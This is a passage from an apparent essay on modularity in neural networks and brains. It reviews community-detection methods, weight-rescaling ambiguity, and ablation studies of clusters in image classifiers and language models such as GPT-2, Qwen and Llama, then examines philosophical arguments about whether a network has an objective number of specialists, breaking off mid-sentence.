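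Soligo and colleagues report that the standard Louvain algorithm is bad at finding modules in layered networks that have not fully separated into pieces. Input features connect to many neurons, and the null model of Q ignores the fact that edges run only between adjacent layers. The modules Louvain found often failed to span several layers. Soligo and colleagues therefore left the inputs out at first, assigned them to modules afterwards, and merged neighbouring modules whenever this raised the sum of two scores. One measures how isolated the modules are, and the other measures how well the modules in the weights agree (by adjusted Rand index) with the modules in a graph of correlated activity.

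The merging increased average isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7%. These gains are partly automatic, because the algorithm selected its mergers to produce them. The final number of modules also depends on adding the two scores with equal weight.

### Rescaling a neuron

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, its output becomes 10 times as large. If we then divide its outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives the same input as before. The network computes the same function, but the edge weights in its graph have changed.

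A small example shows that the best partition can change too. Suppose input 1 feeds neuron 1, which feeds output 1, and input 2 feeds neuron 3, which feeds output 2. All four weights are 5, and neurons 1 and 3 have no bias. Neuron 2 connects the two chains. It receives input 1 through a weight of 1, has a bias of 1, and feeds output 2 through a weight of 3. We want to divide the graph into two clusters.

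| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from input 1 to neuron 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Bias of neuron 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Weight from neuron 2 to output 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Amount added to output 2 when input 1 is 3 | (3 + 1) × 3 = 12 | (30 + 10) × 0.3 = 12 |
| n-cut with neuron 2 in the cluster of output 2 | 0.085 | 0.660 |
| n-cut with neuron 2 in the cluster of input 1 | 0.250 | 0.022 |

Neuron 2 moves from one cluster to the other, and the best n-cut falls to about a quarter of its original value. The network looks much better separated, but its output is the same for every input. The factor of 10 is arbitrary, and each hidden neuron can have its own factor. A network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons therefore has 1,024 free scales, and infinitely many graphs represent the same function.

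When training penalizes a high n-cut, it can reduce the penalty by using this freedom to move weight from some edges to others, without making the network "any more modular in any real sense", as Filan and colleagues put it. To prevent this in their penalty experiments, they rescale every hidden neuron after each training step so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias add up to 2, and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. In the example, this gives both versions of neuron 2 an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, so the two graphs become identical and neuron 2 joins the cluster of output 2.

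The remedy removes the ambiguity by adopting one of several possible conventions. If we instead fix the squares of the outgoing weights at 2, neuron 2 has an incoming weight of 2.12 and an outgoing weight of 1.41, and it joins the cluster of input 1. Both conventions preserve the network's function equally well.

The measured clusters can still be meaningful, because training doesn't set scales at random. An L2 penalty, for example, is lowest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. But a cluster boundary that moves while the network's function stays the same depends on more than that function.

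### Transformers

Filan and colleagues limited their conclusions to image classifiers. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need a different graph because their components read from and write to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, which runs through the whole model. A component can therefore connect to layers beyond the next one.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, built such a graph for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The graph's 144 nodes are the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. For each pair of heads in different layers, Wang measured how closely the directions the earlier head writes in match the directions the later head reads from. The measure divides by the size of both sets of weights, so multiplying all of one head's weights by 10 would not change it. This avoids the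 scale problem, but a head that writes weakly counts as much as one that writes strongly.

Each pair of heads can interact through three channels, which gives 28,512 possible connections. Wang kept the 1,051 that were exceptionally strong compared with others of the same kind and layer distance. One connected graph contains 133 of the heads and has 717 links. The Louvain algorithm at γ = 1 divided it into five modules of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a Q of 0.283.

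Nine of the ten runs produced five modules and the other produced six. The first run's partition had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.84 with the others, and the lowest was 0.67. The partitions are therefore fairly stable, though repeated runs of one algorithm tend to understate how much good partitions differ. Every module spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the modules are not just blocks of neighbouring layers like those in the chain of 48.

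The score is unimpressive because a search would find nearly the same Q in a graph with no groups. The formula of Guimerà and colleagues gives about 0.27 for a random graph with this many nodes and links. The formula ignores link weights, and a proper test would compare Wang's graph with rewired copies of it.

Better evidence for the modules comes from tests that don't rely on the modularity score. All five of GPT-2's known induction heads, which help the model repeat a sequence it has already seen, fell into one module in every run. Wang also tested that module's function by disabling it to see which ability suffered. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) applies similar tests to heads grouped by their activity instead of their weights.

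*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that a graph structure with positive modularity (Q) appears during training in the weights of a new kind of language model. Random graphs can also have positive Q, so this is weak evidence of modules. The paper's picture of the graph also suggests a dense core with a sparse periphery, which the paper describes as consistent with modules. But such a network could equally well have a single centre, in which case dividing it into several modules would split the core.

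## Whether clusters in artificial networks do separate jobs

The weights of a trained network show which neurons are strongly connected, but not what those neurons do. To find out whether a cluster does a separate job, researchers switch it off and see what the network can no longer do, record which inputs activate it, or measure how its activity changes the output. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

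### Switching off clusters in image classifiers

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues tested clusters in image classifiers, from small MLPs trained on handwritten digits to large networks trained on ImageNet. They built two graphs of each network, one from its weights and one linking neurons whose activity rose and fell together across many images. They then used spectral clustering to divide the smaller networks into 16 clusters and the ImageNet networks into 32. Because layers at different depths tend to represent different things, they split each cluster by layer and tested the pieces.

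The researchers compared the importance and coherence of each piece with those of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They matched the sizes because removing 50 neurons usually does more damage than removing five. A piece is important if accuracy drops when the researchers silence it, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same thing. They measured coherence in several ways, such as how strongly one specially designed image could excite the whole piece.

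The results for importance seem contradictory at first. Hod and colleagues ranked each piece among its random groups and combined the ranks into a score that is 0.98 by chance and higher when many pieces rank near the top. The score was above 0.98 in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, reaching 2.54. But in 13 of the 20, the average piece did less damage than the average random group.

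Both can be true because high ranks raise the score much more than low ranks reduce it. A piece that ranks above all 19 random groups counts as 3.7 in the average, and one that ranks below all 19 counts as 0.03. If half the pieces ranked at the top and half at the bottom, the score would be 1.86, although the pieces as a whole would be no more important than random groups. Clustering therefore found some unusually important groups and many unimportant ones. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the typical piece did about half as much damage as a random group, while in VGG-16, an ImageNet network, it did about one and a half times as much.

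Hod and colleagues count this as a positive result because they want to find groups that deserve closer study. That is fair, but the result is weak evidence that the whole network consists of specialists, because if it did, most clusters should matter.

The results for coherence were also mixed. Silencing a piece that specialised in dogs would hurt the network's accuracy on dogs more than on cars. In all 20 combinations, however, silencing the average piece affected the classes more evenly than silencing a random group. Silencing a piece will affect all classes evenly if it does little damage, but that can't explain the result for VGG-16, where silencing pieces did more damage than silencing random groups.

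Single images excited many clusters unusually strongly. The effect was largest in the CIFAR-10 network with clusters based on activity, where an image could excite a cluster about twice as strongly as a random group of neurons. Part of this effect comes from the clustering itself, which had already grouped neurons with similar activity. Clusters based on weights avoid this problem. Their gain over random groups was between 9% and 22% in the two VGG networks trained on ImageNet, and close to zero or negative in the smaller networks.

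Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between clusters based on weights and those based on activity, or between clustering the whole network and clustering each layer separately. Some experiments on smaller networks gave similar results with eight or 12 clusters instead of 16. This makes it more likely that the important groups are real. But if several partitions with different numbers of clusters do about equally well, we can't use the tests to determine which partition or number is right.

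### Grouping by inputs or by outputs

Two neurons can seem to do the same job because they respond to the same inputs or because they have the same effect on the output. Suppose a network has four hidden neurons, where neurons 1 and 2 respond to vertical strokes and neurons 3 and 4 to horizontal ones. Neurons 1 and 3 make the network more likely to answer "4", and neurons 2 and 4 make it more likely to answer "7". Grouping by inputs gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while grouping by outputs gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both partitions describe the network correctly, but the adjusted Rand index between them is −0.5, below the 0 expected by chance.

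In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) measured the similarity of hidden neurons in trained classifiers in several ways, some based on inputs ("upstream") and some on outputs ("downstream"). They then grouped the neurons by maximising modularity. The upstream methods usually agreed well with each other, as did the downstream methods, but the two families agreed little with each other.

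The number of functional modules therefore depends on what we mean by "function". The disagreement may also help explain why clusters in image classifiers can share a visual feature without specialising in a class, since a stroke or a texture is useful for recognising many things.

Lange and colleagues also found that dropout greatly increased the modularity of hidden layers, while other kinds of regularisation had smaller effects. This fits the evidence from weights, where dropout made MLPs more clusterable. But upstream and downstream groupings differ, so a high modularity score under either one doesn't show that the network has a single set of functional parts.

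Instead of looking for clusters and asking what they do, researchers can choose a job and look for the part that does it. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, describes a method that works on individual weights:

1. Train a network on a whole task, such as adding and multiplying, and then freeze its weights.
2. Choose one part of the task, such as adding.
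3. Search for a mask that keeps some weights and deletes the others, with a penalty for every weight it keeps, so that the network can still add.
4. Invert the mask, which deletes the weights it kept and restores the others, and test the network on both parts of the task.

If the weights in the mask are needed only for adding, the network with the inverted mask should still be able to multiply but not add. Inverting the mask therefore tests whether a part is exclusive to one job, which silencing the part and measuring overall accuracy does not. One neuron can also contribute to several modules through different weights, which a partition of the neurons does not allow.

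The method can't show how many specialized parts a network has, though, because the researcher decides how many jobs to look for. Searching for a mask is also a kind of training, so it could assemble a part that adds well by itself even if the intact network adds in a different way.

### Separate wiring without separate jobs

Even perfectly separate modules may not do separate jobs. Suppose an engineer builds a network from two halves with no connections between their hidden neurons, shows both halves every image, and averages their outputs. Each half could learn the whole task, in which case silencing either one would lower accuracy a little on every class.

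*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also notes that, in real networks, architectural separation does not guarantee meaningful roles. It argues that forcing weights into clusters lowers accuracy and still doesn't make the clusters specialise. Clustering doesn't always lower accuracy, since Filan and colleagues planted clusters in the starting weights of an MNIST network without reducing it. But their result concerned only how separate the clusters were, and they might all have been doing the same thing.

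The paper's own method makes groups of neurons compete for inputs during training, so that only some groups process each input. The networks stayed close to normal accuracy, and each group's activity became correlated with particular classes. This is fairly good evidence of a division of labour in a network that sends each image to only a few groups, because the other groups can't contribute to the answer. The same incentives also produced specialised groups when training was dense rather than sparse. As with the networks trained to separate into modules, these results show that training can produce specialists, but they don't establish that ordinary training does so.

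### A module of attention heads in GPT-2

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers already know what some of their parts do. Wang found five modules among GPT-2's attention heads, and one of them contained all five of the induction heads that help the model copy text. If this module specialises in copying, the model should lose that ability when the module is removed.

Wang gave the model 128 random tokens (words or pieces of words) followed by a copy of them. The first block is unpredictable, but a model that can copy should predict the second well. The intact model typically gave the correct token in the second block a probability of about 81%. Wang then froze the output of the module's 30 heads at its average, so that it no longer depended on the text. The typical probability fell to less than 0.001%, and the model's advantage on the second block over the first shrank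 by 94.7%. Freezing random sets of 30 heads from the same layers typically shrank it by only 2% or 3%.

Freezing parts of the module shows how its heads share the work. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8% of the advantage, and freezing only the other 25 removed 72.9%. One of those 25 attends to the previous token. When Wang froze that head alone, it removed only 1.9%, and freezing the remaining 24 removed only 13.5%, far less than freezing all 25 together. Testing the heads one at a time would have missed most of this effect.

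The removal test gave less clear results in some of the other models:

| Model | Heads in the module | Loss from five induction heads | Loss from whole module | Loss from random heads in the same layers | Loss from random heads outside the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
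| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means the model did worse on the copy than on the original. In GPT-Neo, random heads were nearly as damaging as the module, so Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the module is so large that half of the random heads from the same layers had to come from the module. The comparison with heads outside the module is much cleaner, but a module with 43% of a model's heads probably contributes to many abilities.

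The module of 30 attention heads in GPT-2 does more than copy random tokens. It includes two of the three known "name-mover" heads, which help the model finish a sentence such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to" with "Ann". Freezing the module also lowered the typical probability of the correct next token in ordinary text by about 40%. Some of that drop could come from losing the ability to copy, because ordinary text repeats names and phrases. The module is necessary for copying, but the experiment doesn't show that copying is its only job.

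Wang chose this module because its function was already known, and did not test the other four. The evidence therefore supports only one functional part in GPT-2. Wang's ten runs of the Louvain algorithm also produced somewhat different modules, and one run scored higher (0.285) than the partition Wang tested (0.283).

All ten runs used γ = 1. Trying other values would show whether there are five modules over a wide range of γ and whether they keep the same members. If a higher γ split the 30 heads into one group with the induction heads and another with the name-movers, researchers could run removal tests that freeze each group separately, to see whether copying and choosing names can be impaired independently. If the heads stayed together over a wide range of γ, that would be better evidence for the module's boundary than ten runs at one value.

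### Modules that exclude each other by design

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for larger functional parts in three Qwen2.5 language models. They recorded each neuron's response to many texts, relative to its own average. They then divided the neurons and the texts into K groups each, and paired the groups so that each group of neurons was especially active on its own group of texts.

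Their score multiplies the average activity within the pairs by a balance term, which is highest when the pairs are of similar size. The algorithm moves neurons and then texts to whichever group raises the score most, until nothing changes. For the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, the results were:

| K | Average activity within pairs (standard deviations) | Balance (millions) | Score (millions) | Accuracy at predicting a text's category |
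|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.445 | 145.2 | 64.6 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |
| 15 | 0.870 | 15.9 | 13.8 | 82.4% |
| 20 | 1.008 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 81.8% |

The score can't be used to choose K because it drops steadily as K increases. Balance falls by about three quarters whenever K doubles, mostly because there are twice as many groups of neurons and twice as many groups of texts, so each pair covers a quarter as much of the data. This fall outweighs the rise in activity. The researchers chose the four values of K themselves.

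The last column comes from a separate test, in which Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a text's category, such as mathematics or translation, from the average activity of the K groups. Accuracy stops improving after 15 groups, but this doesn't establish 15 as the right number, because ordinary k-means reached 79.3% with 20 groups, only slightly less than the new method. Two different partitions of the neurons can therefore carry almost the same information about a text's category.

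The word "decoupled" in the title of Yu and colleagues' paper refers to a constraint of their method, which puts every neuron and every text in exactly one module. They did this to simplify the problem, and they note that earlier studies found considerable overlap between the sets of neurons that different functions use. The method would return separate modules even if most neurons served several functions.

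The modules still make sense, and those for programming, mathematics and writing appear at every K. Larger values divide them further. For example, the single writing module at K = 10 splits into creative, formal and professional writing at K = 20. Like the nested modules of a fly's brain, these suggest that the network can be described at several levels and has no single correct number of parts.

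This evidence shows that some neurons are more active when the model reads about mathematics, but not that the model would get worse at mathematics without them. In Lange and colleagues' terms, Yu and colleagues grouped the neurons by upstream information, and their classifier test also measures upstream information.

### Thousands of small groups in Llama

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effects of much smaller groups of neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated which five neurons in each layer most influenced the model's next word. They then built a graph by joining pairs of neurons that were influential on the same prompts far more often than chance would predict, and used the Leiden algorithm to find groups in it.

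They tested the groups on another ten million prompts. Each test compares the model's predictions before and after some neurons are set to zero, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. If the intact model is certain of a word, a KL divergence of 0.7 means that the altered model gives it a probability of about 50%, and 0.2 means about 82%. A group explains the contribution of certain layers to a prediction if it passes three tests:

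- Necessity: removing the group's neurons from those layers changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: removing the other neurons in those layers and keeping the group changes it by at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: removing the group along with the other neurons changes it by at least 0.7. Without this test, any group would count as sufficient in layers that don't matter.

(In the last two tests, the researchers kept a few neurons that are influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.)

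One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the always-influential neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. Removing nearly all the neurons in those layers gave 3.15, less than removing the six alone, probably because the other neurons push the prediction in a different direction when the six no longer balance them.

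Removing any one of the six hardly changed the prediction, because the others compensated. Shilov and colleagues compare the arrangement to redundant voting. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Of the prompts on which the full "an" group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". This is good evidence that the group has a consistent job, but not that it has only one, because its neurons could also contribute slightly to other predictions without meeting the thresholds.

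Setting neurons to zero may also exaggerate their importance. Wang froze heads at their average output because later parts of a network may depend on that average even when it carries no information about the text. But in the "an" experiment, setting six random neurons to zero left most predictions nearly unchanged. If setting neurons to zero does extra damage, it also makes the sufficiency test harder to pass.

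Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Some of this success is luck, because the researchers tested thousands of groups, each on many combinations of its layers. In a smaller experiment, they shuffled the neurons between groups within each layer. The shuffled groups still covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups, so most of the real groups' coverage is not due to chance.

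The smaller experiment also tested other ways of choosing influential neurons. The main method multiplies how active a neuron is by how much a small change in its activity would affect the prediction. Using only the second factor reduced coverage to 6.3%, and using only activity reduced it to between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below the shuffled groups. That comparison slightly favors the shuffled groups, because they were made of neurons the main method had already selected. The result is still a reason to be cautious about inferring a group's function from activity alone, as the Qwen study does, although the modules in that study are much larger.

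No single γ was enough to find all these groups. Shilov and colleagues tried 14 values and measured how many prompts the resulting groups covered:

| Values of γ | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| 256 | 5.74% |
| 128 and 512 | 8.13% |
| 128, 256 and 512 | 9.03% |
| six values from 32 to 1,024 | 10.28% |
| all 14 values from 0.25 to 2,048 | 10.37% |

The best single value, 256, isn't in the best pair. Pooling partitions probably helps because the groups range from two neurons to more than a hundred, and a single γ often fails on networks with modules of very different sizes. It probably also helps because each partition puts a neuron in only one group, so using several lets the neuron belong to a different group in each. The groups that passed the tests therefore come from six partitions, and no single partition contains them all.

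The number of groups also depends on γ and on how many prompts a group must explain to be counted. At γ = 256, 5,281 groups explained at least ten prompts. Other values of γ give different groups, some of which overlap with these, and a minimum of one prompt or a hundred would change the count.

A language model sorted the groups at γ = 256 by what they seemed to do. The largest class, with 42.3% of the groups, completed common phrases such as "each other". Another 19.5% suppressed particular words, such as "fraction", that the network would otherwise predict too often. Only 3.7% retrieved facts or did computations such as addition and multiplication. Shilov and colleagues caution that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

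They also say that the method could have missed a group for the prompts where it found none. Still, about 90% of the prompts have no known small group that explains even one layer's contribution.

### What removal tests and graph scores can establish

Graph scores are useful for suggesting groups to test. GPT-2's 144 attention heads can form more than 10³⁰ groups of 30, far too many to test, and removing heads one at a time misses groups whose members can replace each other. Clustering narrows the choice to a handful of candidates, and it doesn't require knowing what they do, which the graph doesn't record.

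A removal test can show that a network depends on a group for some ability, but it gives much less information about where the group ends. In the office of ten people, only A keeps the accounts. If the company sends A, B and C home, that work stops, so ABC passes a removal test for accounting, as would any other group that includes A. If J can also keep the accounts, the work continues when A is sent home, and A seems irrelevant to it.

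Comparing a group with random groups of the same size, as Wang did, shows that its members matter more than others, but not that its boundary is in the right place. All five induction heads were in the same module in each of Wang's ten runs, so several slightly different modules might pass this test equally well. Comparing the group with groups from rival partitions would be a better test.

An ability can also depend on something other than a group of nodes. Wang found that deleting two directions from GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream removed 92.3% of the model's copying advantage, while deleting two random directions had almost no effect. Copying therefore depends on two dimensions of a channel that every head can use, as well as on 30 particular heads. If a specialist is anything whose removal stops copying, then the heads and the two directions are both specialists.

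To show that two groups have separate jobs, researchers need to remove each group in turn and measure both abilities. Removing the first group should damage mainly the first ability, and removing the second should damage mainly the second. Testing GPT-2's five modules this way would take at least 25 measurements, one for each pairing of a module with an ability. Wang's experiment provides one of these, plus a measure of general damage. Even if removing each module damaged only its own ability, that would not rule out other partitions. The six modules found in another run could pass the same test, with the jobs defined slightly differently.

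## The argument from non-unique partitions to the denial of objective specialists

The number of modules that researchers find in a brain or a trained network changes with the graph, the score, γ and sometimes the run of the search. This suggests an argument against the idea that a network objectively contains some number of specialists:

1. A network has an objective number of specialists only if the network itself, and not the analyst, fixes how it divides into specialists.
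2. Community detection leaves the division open, because the result depends on the choice of graph, score and γ, and on which of several near-tied partitions a search returns.
3. Nothing else fixes the division.
4. Therefore no network has an objective number of specialists.

The conclusion is only about the number of specialists, and it doesn't follow that there are no objective ones. A hiker may have no good answer to how many hills she can see, because high saddles join some of them, and still be standing on a hill.

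### What it means for a network to fix its division

The requirement of a fixed division is slightly too strong, because an objective count needs only that every acceptable division has the same number of groups. On the plain ring of 100 nodes, for example, ten partitions tie for the highest Q, and all of them have ten arcs. The network and the score together determine the number of groups but not their members. Few of the networks in this debate meet this weaker condition, and even on the ring, a slightly higher γ gives eleven arcs instead of ten.

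It also matters whether the analyst's choice determines the answer or only selects the question. Someone has to decide whether a skyscraper's height includes its antenna. We still think skyscrapers have objective heights, because each way of measuring has a definite answer that the person measuring can't change.

Some choices in community detection change what is being described, so different results needn't contradict each other. For example, a graph of fibre tracts and a graph of correlated activity can have different modules. Colombo (2013), in *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate*, grants that every step in building a brain network involves choices that affect the result, but replies that these choices aren't arbitrary because they depend on the research question, background knowledge about the brain and the available techniques.

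This reply works well for the choice of graph and less well for γ. Few researchers have a question about the brain that requires γ = 1.5 rather than 2, and some chose γ partly by looking at the modules it gave. The reply doesn't work at all for near-ties. The partitions of the Facebook network into 28 and 13 modules had almost identical scores, and both are answers to the same question about the same graph at the same γ. The analyst's purposes had already guided the choice of graph and γ before the tie appeared. Near-ties are therefore the hardest case for anyone who believes in an objective count.

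### Networks with one good division, many or none

An algorithm can return the wrong partition even when a right one exists. At γ = 1, maximising Q merges the cliques in a ring of 30 into pairs, but raising γ, using consensus clustering or fitting a block model can each recover the 30 separate cliques. These methods rest on different assumptions, so their agreement is good evidence that the cliques are a feature of the network.

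The plain ring provably has nothing of this kind. Every node has the same position as every other, so turning the ring by one node leaves the network unchanged. A rule that used only the edges and always returned a single partition would have to return one that the turn also leaves unchanged. No partition into ten arcs meets this condition, because the turn moves all the boundaries. The only partitions into connected groups that meet it are the one with all 100 nodes together and the one with every node alone. A realist about modules can accept this, because it is also an objective fact about the ring that it is one undivided whole.

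The best partition of the ten-person office is clearly ABC, DEF and GHIJ. The second-best partition, which merges the two trios, scores about 16% lower. The three groups remain the best partition for every γ from about 0.34 to 2.67.

So community detection determines a single division in some networks but not in others. Good and colleagues expect maximising Q to work well on a fairly small network with a few modules that neither overlap nor contain smaller ones. Brains and language models are not like that, so the premise that partitions are non-unique is probably true of the systems that matter most here. But it isn't true of all networks, so it has to be shown for each one.

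Near-ties are also poor evidence that a network lacks modules. We should expect many near-ties in a network with many clear modules, because many different mergers of those modules barely lower modularity, and also in a network with no modules, such as the plain ring.

The good partitions of these networks differ in what they have in common:

| Network | Partitions compared | Sets of nodes that always stay together | Number of groups |
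|---|---|---|---|
| Office | the only one within 15% of the best score | 3 groups | 3 |
| Ring of 30 cliques | all those that leave each clique single or pair it with a neighbour | 30 cliques | 15 to 30 |
| Plain ring of 100 nodes | the ten best | none larger than a single node | 10 |

Stable cores, the sets of nodes that stay together across partitions, are better evidence of whether a network has parts than a stable number of groups is. The best partitions of the plain ring all have the same number of groups, but no two nodes are together in all of them. In the clique ring, the number of groups differs between partitions by a factor of two, but no partition splits a clique.

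Researchers can also use good partitions to bound the number of groups. If no two nodes in a set share a group in any good partition, each of those partitions must have at least as many groups as the set has nodes. In the ring, one node from every second clique gives such a set, with 15 nodes. The bounds depend on which partitions researchers admit. If γ may take any value, the bounds for any connected network run from one group to one group per node, so they exclude no possible number of groups.

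Lower bounds on the number of clusters may be easier to defend than upper bounds. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, cites a result about the peaks of a statistical distribution, where data points are densest. For any distribution, there is another with as many more peaks as we like, so similar that no amount of data could distinguish the two. Data can therefore show that a distribution has at least three peaks, but never that it has only three. The result doesn't apply directly to the weights of a trained network, because researchers know them exactly. It is more relevant to correlations from a ten-minute brain scan, which are estimates from a sample.

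### Modules as real, as plural and as relative to a purpose

Colombo makes a strong case for treating modules as objective. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about the mind's modules since at least Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor listed nine features, including speed, a restricted subject matter and limited access to information stored elsewhere, and counted a system as modular if it had most of them to some interesting extent. Later writers such as Peter Carruthers, Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban instead defined a module by its specialised function. Colombo objects that both definitions are vague because they leave open how restricted the subject matter must be and how many functions a mechanism can have before it stops being specialised.

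He argues that measures from network science have explicit mathematical definitions and that each gives a precise number of modules. He admits that the numbers differ between methods but holds that most methods give coherent results that "validate each other". Two of the studies he surveys looked at physical connections in the cortex, one dividing it into 998 regions and the other into 45, and both found six modules. Studies of brain activity also found modules, some with smaller modules inside them.

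This is good evidence that brains have modules, because if very different methods all find them, the explanation is probably something in the brain. It is weaker evidence that there are six, because the two sets of six may have different members, and 45 regions are too few to form many small modules. A precise definition also doesn't make a boundary real. A law that sets adulthood at 18 is precise, but legislators chose the age. Similarly, a researcher who maximises Q at γ = 1 gets an exact answer, but the vagueness that Colombo dislikes remains in the question of why γ should be 1.

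A realist can also say that a brain has one true division and that Q is too coarse to find it, as it was on the clique ring. But a single search of the plain ring, which has no one true division, also returns ten groups with a high score. A realist who says this about a particular brain therefore needs evidence other than the score.

Another option is to define the true partition by the network's history. Peel and colleagues define the true communities as those that the process generating the network used to place its edges. By this definition, some networks have a true number of groups that nobody can recover from the edges. When Filan and colleagues planted ten groups in the starting weights of a neural network, ten was the true number of planted groups, whatever a later clustering returned. But a network's history seems to be the wrong basis for identifying specialists, because what a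 part of a network does now depends on its present connections, not on how they arose.

Pluralists think that one system can have several correct divisions. Hennig gives the example of a distribution made of five bell-shaped clouds of points. Two are close together on the left, one is in the middle, and two share a centre on the right. The distribution has five components, four peaks (the clouds on the right share one) and, with a suitable cutoff, three dense regions (the clouds on the left merge into one). These numbers are all correct and don't conflict, because they count different things. Asking k-means for five clusters gives yet another partition, which looks odd when plotted but is right for someone who wants five central points that represent all the points as closely as possible.

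Pluralism holds that the divisions are real and denies only that one of them is privileged. Biologists get different numbers when they count species, genera and families, but they don't infer that animals fall into no groups. Similarly, the question "How many functional networks does the cortex have?" is incomplete until someone names a level. Good and colleagues agree that, strictly speaking, a hierarchy has no "correct" partition, and that a good partition at best identifies the modules at one level.

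Pluralism can admit too many levels. Biologists often define a species by which animals can interbreed, though they dispute the details, so the level of species has a meaning that doesn't come from a clustering method. A value of γ usually has no such meaning, and if every γ defined a real level, the plain ring would have a real division into ten arcs and another into eleven. Pluralists therefore need a further test, such as whether a partition persists over a wide range of γ or matches something outside the graph.

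On a more radical view, the correct division depends on a purpose. von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can judge a clustering without asking why someone wants it and what they will do with it. They suggest classifying clustering problems by use instead of searching for one best algorithm. In one of Hennig's examples, a database that shows users one picture from each group of images needs groups that a single member can represent. In another, a company that divides its customers into market segments needs groups that its staff can describe with a few variables. The best clusters for one of these purposes may be useless for the other.

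An answer can depend on the researcher's purpose without being arbitrary. Hennig adopts the philosopher Hasok Chang's idea that reality is whatever isn't subject to one's will. Researchers choose what they require of a cluster, but the data determine which clusters, if any, meet the requirement. Hennig often saw researchers realise from their results that they had asked for the wrong thing. Some only discovered that they had no use for small clusters when their preferred method produced them.

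Hennig also distinguishes discovering real structure from splitting up data for practical reasons, though he sees a gradual transition between the two. Marx defined social classes by who owned the means of production and considered them an essential part of society. Others define them by occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact, and may regard them only as a convenient way to describe inequality. Inequality is real on either view, and the dispute is over whether it comes in separate classes.

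The purpose-relative view suits an engineer better than a theorist of consciousness. An engineer can say what the modules are for, but whether a patient is conscious presumably doesn't depend on what a neuroscientist plans to do with a partition. If specialists matter to consciousness, the theorist has to specify which partition is relevant.

Finally, modules may be real but have vague boundaries. Many philosophers count a vague statement as true if it holds on every acceptable way of making it precise, and false if it fails on every one. Suppose that the acceptable partitions of the clique ring are those that leave each clique single or pair it with a neighbour. Then it is true that each clique belongs together and that there are at least 15 modules, but neither true nor false that there are exactly 20. Hennig notes that clustering is discontinuous in borderline cases, which helps explain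 why counts in particular cause trouble. As two clusters drift apart, the count at some stage changes from one to two, although the data points have hardly moved.

On this view, the argument is right that many networks have no exact number of modules, but there are still plenty of objective facts about their modules. The weakness of this view is that someone has to decide which partitions are acceptable, by setting a tolerance on Q or a range of γ. That choice doesn't affect claims that hold under every reasonable tolerance, but the claim that a network has exactly seven modules will rarely be one of them.

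### Specialists identified by what they do

A unique partition wouldn't determine how many specialists a network has. In the office, B, E and H do the safety inspections together although they belong to three different modules. By the same reasoning, the lack of a unique partition doesn't show that the number of specialists is unsettled. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that nothing else fixes the division, and the obvious objection is that function could fix it.

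Colombo himself distinguishes how modular the brain is from how specialised its parts are. He describes two of Barrett's hypotheses about why brains grew. The first is that evolution favoured more processing power, and larger brains became more modular as a by-product, without necessarily becoming more specialised. The second is that evolution favoured new specialised regions, and brains grew to make room for them. A modular connectome is evidence of more specialisation only if the second hypothesis is right, and we may not be able to tell which is right from the connectome alone.

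Zerilli (2021), in *Modules Reconsidered*, treats dissociability as the essential feature of a module, meaning roughly that a module can operate or fail separately from the rest of the system. Removal tests look for this property. Zerilli thinks the only likely candidate in the brain is something like a cortical column, a narrow column of cells running through the thickness of the cortex. If so, the brain has far more modules than the seven or seventeen networks in fMRI studies. But even a column may not qualify, because its connections to the rest of the brain may change what it does so much that it no longer responds consistently to the same input.

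Counting specialists by dissociation also requires choices, starting with a threshold. Suppose a network has three parts, and we measure how much of each ability is lost when we remove one of them:

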